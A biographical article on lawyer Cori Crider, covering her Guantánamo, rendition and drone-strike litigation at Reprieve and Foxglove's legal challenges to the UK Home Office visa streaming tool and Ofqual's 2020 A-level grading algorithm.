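# Cori Crider: from Guantánamo lawyer to campaigner against tech monopolies

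## Education and the route to Reprieve

Cori Crider is an American lawyer who has spent most of her career at London organisations, bringing cases first against governments and then against technology companies as well. She joined the legal charity Reprieve in 2006, straight from Harvard Law School, and stayed for twelve years. Her clients included prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, survivors of drone strikes and victims of rendition, the secret transfer of a person to another country to be detained or interrogated outside any legal process. From 2009 to 2016, according to Middle East Eye's *Cori Crider*, she directed Reprieve's Abuses in Counter-Terrorism team. In 2019 she, Martha Dark and Rosa Curling founded Foxglove, a non-profit that brings and supports legal cases over how governments and companies use technology. She stepped back as a director in September 2024, after what Foxglove's *Cori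 Crider* calls "our first five years", and turned to monopoly policy. She is now a senior fellow at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns in Washington against concentrated corporate power, and at the Future of Tech Institute, according to Open Markets Institute's *Our People » Cori Crider*. She is also an honorary professor at University College London's law faculty.

### From Texas to Harvard

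Crider grew up in a small town south of Dallas. Both her parents were scientists, and she credits them with teaching her to ask questions in a place where people tended to distrust anyone who did. "I guess you would call it Trumpville now," she said of the wider community in Welcome to the Jungle's *This is how power is now exercised* (2020). She took her first degree at the University of Texas and was still a student there on September 11, 2001. The first prisoners reached Guantánamo four months later. She remembers seeing one of them in an orange suit, strapped to a hospital trolley, and wondering how that fitted with the values Americans claimed to hold. She has called this her foundational moment as a lawyer. She thought the wider response to the attacks was racist, disastrous and a collective punishment of the world's Muslims.

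In Duke University Libraries' *Crider, Cori*, a clip from a 2015 interview, Crider describes sitting across from clients at Guantánamo and thinking of everything she had done since they arrived: finished university, gone to law school, found a job and represented them for years. "And in all that time," she says, "they've just been there."

An alumni profile that Harvard Law School published in about 2013 dates the turning point later, to the summer after her first year there, which for the class of 2006 would normally have been 2004. In that account, she had arrived at Harvard with only a vague notion of doing good. Both versions could be true, since she could easily have become angry some years before she settled on a career. That summer she was an intern at a small human rights organisation and sat in on a meeting with a human rights official from the Bush administration. The official defended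 the government's counter-terrorism programme, including detention at Guantánamo and the holding of children without charge or trial. She was angry that a human rights official would defend these things, and she decided to spend her career fighting them.

While still at Harvard, she also did human rights work unrelated to terrorism. The law school's human rights clinic took her to Cambodia to research hydropower development, and she spent her second summer with a human rights litigator whose cases were mostly about corporate accountability. The corporate work looks more relevant now than it could have in 2006, because she later made a second career of suing companies. She returned to counter-terrorism when she had to look for a job.

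She found Reprieve through her own research. She told Welcome to the Jungle that she had heard "some guy in London" was representing the detainees, so she rang him and asked whether she could do it too if she found a fellowship to pay for it. Reprieve sponsored her applications, and she won two fellowships from Harvard. The caption to Richard Keith Wolff's *Cori Crider*, a photograph from a 2009 speaking tour, describes her funding as a human rights fellowship from the law school. She joined as Reprieve's third Guantánamo lawyer and has never had a job at a law firm. In the alumni profile, she advised Harvard students to read the news, see who is quoted on the issues they care about, and look up the small organisations nobody has heard of, which is more or less what she did herself. She said the pay is worse, but a young lawyer gets real litigation to do.

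### Guantánamo and the right to a judge

The United States opened the prison in January 2002 on a naval base that it has leased from Cuba since 1903, under terms that leave Cuba with "ultimate sovereignty" over the land but give the United States complete jurisdiction and control. American forces and their allies were capturing many men in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the administration wanted a secure place to interrogate and hold them. The base also had a legal attraction. In December 2001 two Justice Department lawyers, Patrick Philbin and John Yoo, advised the Pentagon that a federal court could probably not hear a petition from a foreigner held there, because the base lay outside the sovereign territory of the United States. They relied on *Johnson v. Eisentrager*, a 1950 case in which the Supreme Court rejected petitions from German prisoners whom an American military commission had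 convicted of war crimes and the army was holding in occupied Germany. They warned, however, that a judge might see Guantánamo differently.

The petition they had in mind was for habeas corpus, a procedure separate from a criminal trial, in which a judge orders a prisoner's release unless the jailer shows a lawful ground for detention. English courts developed it over several centuries, and the US Constitution forbids suspending it unless public safety requires this during a rebellion or invasion. It mattered so much at Guantánamo because the government had charged hardly any of the men with a crime. Without a trial, a prisoner had no other obvious way to argue that the army had the wrong man and make somebody answer.

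The government relied on the laws of war as well as geography. Those laws allow an army to hold enemy fighters without charge until the fighting ends, so that they cannot return to it. Officials also argued that civilian judges should not second-guess wartime captures. But most of these prisoners had worn no uniform, many denied having fought at all, and nobody could say what would count as the end of a war on terrorism.

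In *Rasul v. Bush*, on 28 June 2004, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that federal courts could hear habeas petitions from Guantánamo. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that the detainees differed from the German prisoners in the Court's 1950 case. They were not citizens of countries at war with the United States, they denied having plotted or fought against it, they had received no hearing, and the United States had exclusive control of Guantánamo. The habeas statute also made no distinction between citizens and foreigners. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought the majority had extended the statute worldwide and would have judges supervising the army's prisons abroad.

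*Rasul* decided who could get into court, but not what rights a prisoner had once there. Because it interpreted an ordinary statute, Congress could undo it by changing the statute, and tried to do so twice. The Detainee Treatment Act of December 2005 removed the courts' power to hear habeas petitions from Guantánamo and offered a much narrower review instead. After the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not apply to pending cases, Congress passed the Military Commissions Act in the autumn of 2006, which did. Crider started work in 2006, the year Congress tried to take away her clients' main legal remedy altogether.

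The Court settled the point on 12 June 2008 in *Boumediene v. Bush*, which held by five votes to four that the constitutional guarantee of habeas corpus applies at Guantánamo, so an ordinary Act of Congress cannot remove it. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that formal sovereignty could not decide the question alone, because the government could then escape the Constitution by leasing land from another country. He considered who the prisoners were, what process they had received, where the United States had captured and was holding them, and what practical obstacles stood in the way of a hearing. He found that the narrower review was not an adequate substitute for habeas corpus, chiefly because a prisoner had too little chance to introduce new evidence of his innocence. In dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Court was striking down the most generous procedures any American government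 had ever given foreign enemy prisoners, and Scalia predicted that the ruling would cause American deaths.

The judgment sent the cases back to trial judges to review the evidence against each prisoner, but freed nobody by itself. A judge ordered the release of Lakhdar Boumediene, the Algerian who gave the case its name, on 20 November 2008, but the United States did not fly him to France until 15 May 2009, according to Duke University Libraries' *Guide to the Witness to Guantanamo Video Collection, 2009-2017*. Trial judges granted many of the early petitions. From 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington treated the government's evidence much more favourably, and prisoners seldom won after that.

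### Law, politics and the press

Reprieve had seven staff when Crider arrived. Clive Stafford Smith, the man she had telephoned, was a British lawyer who had made his name defending prisoners on death row in the American South. He co-founded the charity in 1999 to work on the death penalty, and it later took on detention without trial, rendition and extrajudicial killing. Guantánamo cases resembled death row cases in that the public had largely written off the clients and the courts were reluctant to hear them. Stafford Smith had volunteered to act for Guantánamo prisoners in 2002 and was one of the lawyers who brought *Rasul*.

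According to the alumni profile, Reprieve works through law, politics and the media, though not necessarily in that order. At Guantánamo, the political and media work depended on the legal work. Lawyers had won access to the base in *Rasul*, but they had to treat everything a client told them as classified and send their notes to a secure facility in Virginia, where government reviewers decided what could be released. Only cleared material could go to a newspaper or a politician, so the government could slow the press work down. In August 2005, for instance, prisoners resumed a hunger strike on the 5th, and Stafford Smith could not say so in public until the 27th. In April 2013 this process led to an opinion article in the *New York Times* in a prisoner's own name, which Reprieve had helped to place.

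Many of the prisoners thought the court process "a shell game", Crider recalled in another clip from her 2015 interview with Duke University Libraries, and she tended to agree. She told them frankly that she had come to talk about how to make the outside world see them as human beings, not about filing motions. This took time with men who had been cut off for years and had no special reason to trust an American lawyer. She also quizzed new colleagues at Reprieve, who were fresh from law school and keen to get people out "by lawyering". More than 60 of the charity's clients had left Guantánamo by then, and she asked how many owed their release to a judge's final order. They would guess twenty, then ten, then five. The answer was one, Mohammed El-Gharani, whom the United States had taken there at 14 and whose release Judge Richard Leon ordered in early 2009.

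The number probably makes the courts look weaker than they were. It covers only Reprieve's clients, and other lawyers' clients, including Boumediene, did win release orders. It also counts only final orders. A government that expects to lose a hearing, or doesn't want to disclose its evidence, can send the detainee home first, and his release then counts as a political decision. Crider acknowledged part of this when she said that lawyers could visit because of the court. She attributed every other release to "political imperatives".

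According to the alumni profile, she credits Michael Klarman, who taught her constitutional history at Harvard, with first showing her that advocates for social justice have to look beyond the courtroom, take their story to the public and fight wherever they can have the most effect. His history of the Supreme Court and race, *From Jim Crow to Civil Rights* (2004), argues that judges rarely move far ahead of public opinion and cannot do much alone when they try. Ten years after the Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, only about one Black child in a hundred in the South was at school with white children, and it took a mass movement and an Act of Congress to change that. Klarman's argument implies that *Boumediene* was unlikely to empty Guantánamo.

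It is harder to say how much of Crider's practice came from her law school classes. A law school profiling a former student has every reason to mention one of its professors, and Reprieve was already working this way before she joined. According to the profile, Reprieve mostly succeeds in "the court of public opinion", a phrase that also appears in the title of CJLPA's interview with Stafford Smith, *Guantanamo Bay and the Court of Public Opinion*. Perhaps Klarman gave her the reasons for a method that she then learned at Reprieve.

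She was just as unsentimental about which law to use. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe, she said that her side had almost never relied on human rights law as such, "because it tended not to be what would win you your case". American courts paid little attention to international standards in national security cases. English judges were more willing to consider them, but even in England she admired the barrister Dinah Rose's lecture *Beef and Liberty*, which argued for relying on Magna Carta, habeas corpus and the common law. Conservative judges already revered those, but were inclined to distrust human rights arguments, which had received bad press. Crider thought it was bad advocacy to rely on such arguments before them.

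Working in public this way can conflict with a lawyer's duty to individual clients. The case that would most help a campaign may not involve the client who most needs attention that month. Crider told her old law school that the hardest part of the job was balancing strategically important projects against the demands of individual clients.

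## Guantánamo, rendition and drone strikes: the Reprieve years

By about 2013 Crider was representing seventeen Guantánamo prisoners and travelling to Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia to document civilian deaths from drone strikes, according to Harvard Law School's profile. She made much the same argument for all of these people, that a government owes a hearing to anyone it imprisons without charge, hands to a foreign torturer or kills from the air, or to their family. At that hearing, the government would have to show that it had the right person and the legal power to act. If no court would hold a hearing, she took the evidence to newspapers and politicians.

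The American and British governments had serious arguments in their defence. The laws of war, which the United States already relied on to hold the prisoners, also let an army kill enemy fighters without trial. Congress had authorised force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. A public hearing could expose intelligence methods or damage relations with the allies who had helped. Government lawyers also argued that judges lacked the information and expertise to run a military prison or review a missile strike.

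### The client a judge released

When Crider gave her count, Mohammed El-Gharani was the only client a judge had freed. He was 14 when Pakistani forces seized him in late 2001, according to Amnesty International, and 21 when Judge Leon ruled for him on 14 January 2009, as Fox News reported. The Harvard profile makes it sound as if he was still 14 when he won.

The case against him came mainly from two other prisoners, who said he had trained in al-Qaeda camps, fought at Tora Bora in Afghanistan and belonged to a terrorist cell in London. Leon found their statements inconsistent or unverified, according to SCOTUSblog's *Detainee's release ordered*, and called separate classified evidence that he had been a courier "woefully deficient". The final judgment, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Sliti et al v. Bush et al* (2009), ordered the government to take the diplomatic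 steps needed to free him "forthwith". He reached Chad in June. Zachary Katznelson, Reprieve's legal director, spoke for him in CounterPunch's *The Long Ordeal of Mohammed El-Gharani* (2009) and elsewhere, and probably deserves more credit for the victory than Crider.

The count changed in October 2021, after Crider had left Reprieve, when a court granted the petition of another client, Asadullah Haroon Gul. Reprieve described the ruling as the first of its kind in a decade.

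For most of her clients, the obstacle was political. A task force that President Obama set up in 2009 reviewed all 240 remaining prisoners and approved many for release, but Congress then restricted transfers. In June 2013, when Obama was about to appoint an envoy to close the prison, Crider said in a statement carried by Common Dreams (2013) that "people just are not going to move" until the White House took charge. Matthew Olsen, who had led the task force, later agreed in part, telling Jason Breslow in *Matt Olsen* (2017) that no release was free of risk but that politics, not national security, had kept Guantánamo open.

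### The hunger strike and the force-feeding cases

In February 2013 prisoners began a hunger strike against their indefinite detention. By July at least 106 had joined and the military was force-feeding 45 of them, Common Dreams reported. One of the strikers was Samir Moqbel, a Yemeni held at Guantánamo since 2002. According to International Business Times, he told his story to Reprieve's lawyers by telephone through an Arabic interpreter. The *New York Times* printed it on 15 April as "Gitmo Is Killing Me". He had lost about 15 kilogrammes and would not eat "until they restore my dignity", according to The Express Tribune's *Yemeni man describes prisoner abuse at Guantanamo Bay prison* (2013). He also denied the American allegation that he had been one of Osama bin Laden's guards.

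Crider was Moqbel's attorney, though the news reports credit the article to Reprieve's lawyers generally. She took his next account herself, by telephone that July. He told her that guards had beaten him until his mouth bled because he would not give up his blanket, shoes and toothbrush, and that a cameraman had filmed it. Reprieve published *"Punishment" and Beating of Gitmo Hunger-Strikers Revealed by Yemeni Detainee* (2013) the day before Yemen's president was due at the White House.

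Crider also devised Reprieve's legal challenge to force-feeding, according to the International Bar Association's *Cori Crider on torture and human rights* (2016). Guards strapped the prisoner into a restraint chair, and a nurse or doctor passed a tube through his nostril into his stomach and fed him liquid food for 30 to 40 minutes. In June 2013 four prisoners asked the federal trial court in Washington to stop the force-feeding, arguing that they had a constitutional right to refuse medical treatment and that it would keep them from communal prayers during Ramadan.

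Two trial judges refused in July to stop the force-feeding, ruling that Congress had barred courts from hearing complaints about conditions at Guantánamo. One of them, Gladys Kessler, nevertheless called force-feeding "a painful, humiliating and degrading process". Jon Eisenberg, Reprieve's co-counsel, argued the appeal. Crider and Tara Murray are named on the brief, and Crider's sworn declaration gave the judges the prisoners' own accounts. Ahmed Belbacha had told her that one of his nostrils had swollen shut. Abu Wa'el Dhiab said that he was not afraid and that it would be an honour to die.

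On 11 February 2014, in *Aamer v. Obama*, two of three judges on the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the courts could hear the complaint. Congress had banned habeas petitions and every other kind of suit from Guantánamo, but *Boumediene* had struck down only the ban on habeas petitions. The judges therefore had to decide whether a prisoner could use habeas corpus to challenge how his jailers treated him as well as the detention itself. Judge David Tatel held that he could. Judge Stephen Williams dissented because Congress had repeatedly tried to keep these prisoners out of court, and he did not think judges should expand habeas to let them back in. Lawfare called the ruling surprising and pointed out that it applied to prisons generally.

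The court still declined to stop the feeding. Under Supreme Court precedent, a prison may restrict a constitutional right if it has a legitimate reason connected with running the prison, and the government cited keeping prisoners alive and keeping order. The prisoners replied that the government could have no legitimate interest in keeping a man alive just to go on detaining him without trial. Tatel answered that the detention was itself lawful while hostilities continued. He added that if the court wrongly stopped the feeding, a prisoner might die before anyone could correct the error, whereas a prisoner wrongly force-fed would suffer in the meantime but could resume his strike later.

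Dhiab went back to Kessler in April 2014 with a narrower case about the methods of force-feeding. On 16 May she temporarily barred the military from force-feeding him. He offered to accept feeding in the prison hospital if staff left the tube in place between sessions and did not use the chair, but the military refused. On 22 May Kessler let the feeding resume because he might otherwise die, a choice she called "anguishing", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Dhiab v. Obama*. The next day she ordered the government to give his lawyers its videotapes of guards taking him from his cell and medical staff feeding him.

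Kessler rejected the narrower case too, on 7 November, after a three-day hearing. Her opinion, *Dhiab et al v. Bush et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2014), required Dhiab to prove "deliberate indifference" to a serious medical need, a very hard test to meet. His medical experts had worked with cooperative patients in ordinary hospitals. The government's witnesses described prisoners who attacked staff and one who bit his feeding tube in half. Its senior medical officer had tried the tube on himself and found it painless. Kessler thought judges should leave questions like the use of the restraint chair to people with prison and medical expertise.

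By then, though, Dhiab had much of what he had asked for. Shortly before the hearing, the government let him use a wheelchair to reach the feeding room, and guards no longer had to drag him from his cell. Kessler wrote that "common sense and compassion should have dictated a much earlier result." The military probably would not have made these changes when it did without a hearing coming up. The United States sent him to Uruguay in December, which ended his appeal.

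The lawsuit also produced what the International Bar Association calls the first disclosure of videotapes of force-feeding, though the government disclosed them only to lawyers with security clearance. Crider watched the tapes but could not describe them. In a comment published by Reprieve, she said only that Americans would "watch in horror" if they ever saw them. Sixteen press organisations asked Kessler to unseal the recordings, and in October 2014 she agreed, provided the government first hid the identities of its staff.

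The government's first appeal failed because the order was not yet final, but a later one succeeded on 31 March 2017. The government argued that enemies could use the footage as propaganda and that images of the prison's interior would endanger security there. In *Dhiab v. Trump* (2017), all three D.C. Circuit judges agreed to keep the tapes secret, but Judge Raymond Randolph wrote only for himself in the broadest part of the opinion, where he called the claim of a constitutional right to see them "untenable". Just Security's *The D.C. Circuit Gives Short Shrift to Public Access to Guantánamo Proceedings* criticised the suggestion that the public might have no such right in any habeas case. The press fought this last appeal without Dhiab, who filed no brief.

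Secrecy could also cause problems for detainees after they left Guantánamo. Six federal agencies had unanimously cleared Younous Chekkouri, another of Crider's clients, in 2010. The United States sent him to Morocco in September 2015, where the authorities detained him, and his lawyers needed the American files to answer possible charges. Reprieve had been asking for files since 2009. It had given the government a list of thirteen priority documents in 2011 but had received only one, according to Common Dreams (2015).

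### Rendition: the Belhaj case

Abdel Hakim Belhaj led an Islamist group that had fought to overthrow the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi. In early 2004 he and his pregnant wife, Fatima Boudchar, were trying to reach Britain to claim asylum when Malaysian officials detained them. MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told the Libyans where they were. American agents seized the couple in Bangkok and flew them to Tripoli, where Libya held Boudchar for about four months and Belhaj for six years. He said his jailers tortured him.

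In this case, unlike the Guantánamo cases, the government's own correspondence was public. After Gaddafi fell in 2011, Human Rights Watch found a letter in his spy chief's abandoned office. In it, Sir Mark Allen, then MI6's head of counter-terrorism, had written in March 2004 to congratulate the Libyans on Belhaj's arrival, which he called "the least we could do for you and for Libya".

Belhaj and Boudchar sued Allen, the former foreign secretary Jack Straw and several government bodies in 2012. They offered to settle for £1 from each defendant, an apology and an admission of liability, but the government did not accept. It argued that a long-standing rule against ruling on the acts of foreign states barred the case, because English judges could not decide it without also judging what China, Malaysia, Thailand, Libya and above all the United States had done. The High Court largely agreed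 in December 2013. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in October 2014, noting that otherwise no court would ever investigate the allegations, and in January 2017 the Supreme Court unanimously let the claim go ahead. Prosecutors had decided in 2016 that they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone.

The government settled as a trial approached. On 10 May 2018 the attorney general, Jeremy Wright, read the House of Commons a letter from the prime minister, Theresa May, apologising "unreservedly". She accepted that British actions had contributed to the couple's detention, rendition and suffering, and that the government should have done more to reduce the risk of mistreatment. Boudchar received £500,000. Belhaj had not asked for money and received none. Crider told Welcome to the Jungle that "we won that case". In practical terms they did, though the defendants admitted no legal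 liability and no judge ever ruled on what Straw or Allen had done.

Crider ran the Libyan cases for Reprieve from 2016, and Middle East Eye lists her as the family's representative. The London firm Leigh Day acted as solicitors, and English barristers argued the appeals.

The same clients also asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies and can sit in secret, whether the agencies they were suing had spied on their conversations with their lawyers. In February 2015 the government conceded that its rules for handling lawyers' communications had been unlawful since 2010. In April the tribunal found that GCHQ, the electronic surveillance agency, had unlawfully kept two documents containing legal advice to Sami al-Saadi, a second Libyan dissident whom Britain had helped to render in 2004. It ordered GCHQ to destroy the material but awarded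 no compensation, made no finding in Belhaj's favour and found no sign that the government had used the documents to defend itself. Crider's biography at Lawfare includes surveillance of lawyers among the subjects she litigated.

### Drone strikes

In Yemen, Crider interviewed people who had lost relatives to American drones and who, she said, turned out to be completely innocent. Reprieve's best-known Yemeni case concerned a strike on the village of Khashamir on 29 August 2012. Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam, had preached against al-Qaeda there a few days earlier. Three strangers came to see him, and missiles killed all five when he went out to meet them with a relative, Waleed, a policeman.

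Their family sued in Washington in June 2015, represented by private American lawyers working alongside Reprieve. They asked for no money, only a declaration that the strike had been unlawful, and later offered to drop the case in return for an apology and an explanation. A trial judge dismissed the suit in February 2016, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal in June 2017. Both relied on the political question doctrine, under which judges stay out of decisions that the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress. The appeals court reasoned that ruling on whether the strike was lawful would require it to second-guess the president's judgment that it was necessary. Judge Janice Rogers Brown, a conservative, wrote that opinion and a separate one. In the separate opinion she agreed that precedent bound her but, in a complaint close to Crider's own, asked who would check this power if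 judges did not and called congressional oversight "a joke".

The way targets were chosen troubled Crider most. The United States knew the names of some of the men it meant to kill, but in "signature strikes" it fired on people it had not identified because their behaviour matched a pattern that analysts associated with militants, such as visiting a suspected training camp. Much of the evidence was mobile phone data showing where a handset went, which numbers it called and when. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the CIA and the National Security Agency, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning data like this rather than the content of calls.

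Crider told Welcome to the Jungle that, according to leaked documents, the Obama administration did not know the identities of the people it killed in "the vast majority" of strikes outside declared war zones. This overstates what the leaks show. The most famous figure, from *The Drone Papers*, which The Intercept published in October 2015, is that nearly nine in ten people killed by air strikes during five months of an operation in Afghanistan were not the intended targets. But Afghanistan was a war zone, and the military may still be able to identify people who were not its intended targets.

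Two earlier leaks about the CIA's strikes in Pakistan are more relevant. In April 2013, Jonathan Landay of McClatchy Newspapers reported that the strikes had killed up to 482 people in a year, and that the agency had assessed at least 265 of them as Afghan, Pakistani or "unknown" extremists rather than senior al-Qaeda figures. That June, NBC News reported that the CIA had classed about a quarter of those killed over fourteen months as "other militants", a label for people whose group it could not determine. Neither category is quite the same as "unidentified", and the files cover only Pakistan and a short period.

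Crider was right that the United States often killed people it could not name, but no public evidence shows that this was true of the vast majority of those killed. In July 2016 the administration said that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom that kept its own count, put civilian deaths at 380 to 801. Officials said that they had information outside groups lacked and that they did not automatically treat every man of fighting age as a combatant, but they could count a dead man as a combatant without knowing his name. In April 2015 the White House admitted that strikes that January had killed two Western hostages and two American members of al-Qaeda, and that it had not known any of the four were there.

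### From drones to technology

She dates her turn towards technology to her drone work in 2014, although the Harvard profile suggests that she had begun such work earlier. She was struck that officials could take data about a SIM card out of context and use it to decide whether the card's owner lived or died. "I just felt like, Jesus, this is how power is now actually exercised," she told Welcome to the Jungle. She had spent years trying to get judges to look at the evidence against prisoners, but a signature strike could kill someone on evidence that no judge had seen and that might not include his name. According to the Lawfare biography, she went on to write and consult about how the mass sifting of data affects human rights.

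Crider's departure from Reprieve took about two years, which is why sources give different dates. She stepped down as director of the Abuses in Counter-Terrorism team in July 2016, ten years after joining Reprieve, and already knew that she wanted to move on. But she had "one last case, like a person in a bad detective movie", and she worked on it for the Belhaj family until the apology in May 2018, then left.

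## Foxglove: challenging government algorithms and technology companies

Crider spent part of the roughly one year between Reprieve and Foxglove writing and broadcasting about technology. She had begun in 2014 with an article on drone targeting for Al Jazeera America, "Killing in the name of algorithms". In 2019 she presented a two-part documentary for Al Jazeera English, *The World According to AI*. In it she argues that public debate dwells on self-aware machines, although governments and companies already use artificial intelligence to make decisions about people, from drone strikes abroad to policing at home. Much of this software relies on old records. If the police have always searched one neighbourhood more than others, their records will show more crime there, and a program trained on those records will send them back to the same neighbourhood.

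### Setting up Foxglove

Crider met Martha Dark at Reprieve, where Dark was head of operations. They began discussing Foxglove in January 2019 and set it up five months later, according to Welcome to the Jungle. "All I ever do is see problems," Crider said, whereas Dark would list twenty things to do about them. Dark also dealt with funders and the press. Rosa Curling was still a solicitor at Leigh Day, the firm that had acted for Belhaj, in 2020, when she instructed the barristers in both cases that made Foxglove well known. Crider co-directed the legal work, according to Foxglove's *Cori Crider, Director*, and led communications.

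Early on, Foxglove would investigate a system, find a client or partner, raise money and publicity, and rely on outside lawyers for the court work. The Digital Freedom Fund, which pays for digital rights lawsuits in Europe, gave Foxglove an emergency grant for the first legal letter in the visa case and a larger grant for the rest of the case (Digital Freedom Fund, 2020).

Crider argued that software used to make decisions about people had to obey the same law as an official making those decisions. She also argued that a company that depended on people's work owed them the protection of employment law, even if a contractor had hired them. Britain already had laws on discrimination, data protection and the fairness of public decisions, so Foxglove could start suing without waiting for Parliament to regulate algorithms.

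### The visa streaming tool

In 2015 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, introduced a "streaming tool" for visa applications, of which it was handling about 2.9 million a year. The software rated each application green, amber or red before an official decided it, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). Officials were supposed to spend longer on red applications, and had to justify any approval of one to a more senior colleague. The Home Office kept a secret list of nationalities it considered risky, and applicants with those nationalities were automatically rated red. For everyone else, nationality could still count alongside other factors, but the department never disclosed how much.

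The claimant was the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity supported in the case by Foxglove. They began writing to the Home Office in October 2019 and applied for judicial review in June 2020. They argued mainly that the tool discriminated by race, which includes nationality under the Equality Act 2010. But the Act allows a minister to authorise immigration officials to examine applications from particular nationalities more rigorously, and the Home Office had such an authorisation. JCWI therefore had to show that the tool went further and influenced who got a visa.

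It pointed out that about 99.5% of green applications succeeded but only 48.59% of red ones. It argued that an official who saw a red rating would give more weight to anything that counted against the applicant. The figures alone don't prove this, because an accurate tool would also put more of the weak applications in the red group. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, a 2017 report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, provided better evidence. At the busiest point, officials in Istanbul averaged 137 decisions a day each, or just over three minutes per decision. Checks concentrated on surprising results, such as a refused green application or an approved red one, so an official who followed the colours would attract less attention.

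Foxglove quoted the inspector as finding that the tool had become "a de facto decision-making tool", according to UK Human Rights Blog, but he had warned only of a risk that it would. He was particularly concerned that officials might approve green applications too easily. He also thought it sensible to sort applications, given how many there were.

JCWI's other main argument was that the tool created a feedback loop. A nationality could go on the list because its citizens had a high number of "adverse events", such as overstaying a visa, but a refused application also counted as an adverse event. Being on the list led to red ratings, red applications were refused more often, and those refusals helped to keep the nationality on the list. JCWI argued that this was irrational, a ground on which judges can overturn an official decision, because the Home Office was treating the results of its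 own suspicion as new evidence. The tool did not use artificial intelligence, as the minister Seema Malhotra told Parliament (Parallel Parliament's *Visas*, 2024), but updating the list from refusal figures was enough to create the loop.

The Home Office at first maintained that the tool complied fully with the law. On 3 August 2020, government lawyers wrote that the department would stop using it from 7 August, "pending a redesign". They added that this did not mean the home secretary, Priti Patel, accepted the allegations (Trendall, 2020, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*). According to the letter, the department had already moved away from the tool for many kinds of visa, and the drop in travel during the pandemic made it a convenient time for a redesign. The department also rejected Crider's description of the system as "speedy boarding for white people",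 according to the BBC's *Home Office drops 'racist' algorithm from visa decisions*.

Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* called the case the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm. EIN reported that Chai Patel, JCWI's legal policy director, said the decision "effectively concedes the claim". But no judge had ruled on whether the tool was lawful. Mishcon de Reya's *Immigration and artificial intelligence* (2020) reported in June that JCWI had been given permission to proceed, which would mean that a judge thought the case arguable, but neither Foxglove nor the barristers mentioned this when they announced the result. A week later, in a separate case brought by Ed Bridges with the support of the campaign group Liberty, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully.

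It is still fair to say that the lawsuit got the tool withdrawn. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023), in which the chief inspector reviewed the tool's replacement, reports that senior managers acknowledged the legal challenge had made them reconsider. They also said the pandemic had given them a good opportunity to do so, so the government's explanation was not just an excuse. Digital Freedom Fund thinks press coverage probably influenced the decision too.

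At first, staff sorted applications by hand, without considering nationality, using four questions about the applicant's travel history and employment and the trip's cost and length. In October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities under a new ministerial authorisation, and in November it partly automated the process again. Neal found that the new system appeared to comply with equality law and that, apart from a few nationalities treated as low risk, it did not sort people by nationality alone. One manager called it "legally bulletproof". But Neal criticised some of its risk profiles as too broad. One covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular centre, because about 6% of such visitors had later claimed asylum.

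A nationality can now go on the list because of asylum claims or because of refusals under the rules on false information and deception. This is narrower than counting every refusal, but a weaker version of the loop may remain, since officials who check one group more closely will probably find more of its false documents. Crider had wanted more than a redesign. She asked for experts and the public to consider "whether automation is appropriate at all", according to PoliticsHome's *Home Office to end use of 'racist algorithm' for UK visa decisions*, but the Home Office decided that itself.

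### The A-level grades

Two weeks after the Home Office gave way, the government dropped a second algorithm that Foxglove had challenged. On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. They included A-levels, which largely decide who gets into which English university. He told Ofqual, England's exams regulator, to find a way to calculate the grades students would probably have achieved, while keeping results broadly in line with earlier years.

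Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked everyone taking the subject at their school. If more than fifteen students were taking the subject, Ofqual's model did not use the teachers' grades in the final calculation. It calculated how many of each grade the school should get, mainly from the school's results in previous years, with an adjustment for how well the current students had done in earlier exams, and then assigned those grades in rank order. An outstanding student at a school that had never had an A was therefore unlikely to get one.

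The statistics were unreliable for very small classes, so students in classes of five or fewer got the grades their teachers gave them. Teachers' grades were generally higher than the model's, and small classes were more common in private schools, which gave private pupils an advantage.

Foxglove's client was Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old at a state school in Ealing, west London. He had started a petition against the algorithm that more than 250,000 people signed, though he later benefited from the algorithm himself. His lawyers first wrote to Ofqual on 12 August, the day before the results came out. In a press release that day, reproduced in Statewatch's *UK* (2020), Crider said that the system "treats pupils as statistics, not individuals". The model then lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had given. On 14 August the lawyers sent a formal letter, the step before a judicial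 review claim.

They argued that Ofqual had exceeded its legal powers and failed to consult properly on its chosen model, and that the results were irrational and discriminatory. They also relied on data protection law, which restricts "solely" automated decisions that have serious consequences for a person. Ofqual replied that no automated decision-making took place, because teachers and exam board officers were involved, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO acknowledges GDPR concerns over A-level results scandal*. *A-levels and data protection* (2020), on the blog Information Rights and Wrongs, noted that Ofqual's own privacy assessment described a mixture of automated and human elements.

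Ofqual's answer was plausible on the wording of the law, since the model could not work without the teachers' rankings. It was less convincing for students in large classes, whose teachers had supplied grades that the calculation did not use. No court ruled on the question. Even if Ofqual was right about automation, it still had to use the data fairly, so Parfitt-Ford could have lost on automation and won on other grounds.

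Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, defended the model and apologised for its effects when the House of Commons Education Committee questioned him on 2 September (*The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services*, 2020). He said standardisation had given private schools a smaller overall advantage than teachers' unadjusted grades would have, and that 98% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. Ofqual's research director, Michelle Meadows, said its tests had found no bias by ethnicity or social class beyond the gaps that exist in an ordinary year.

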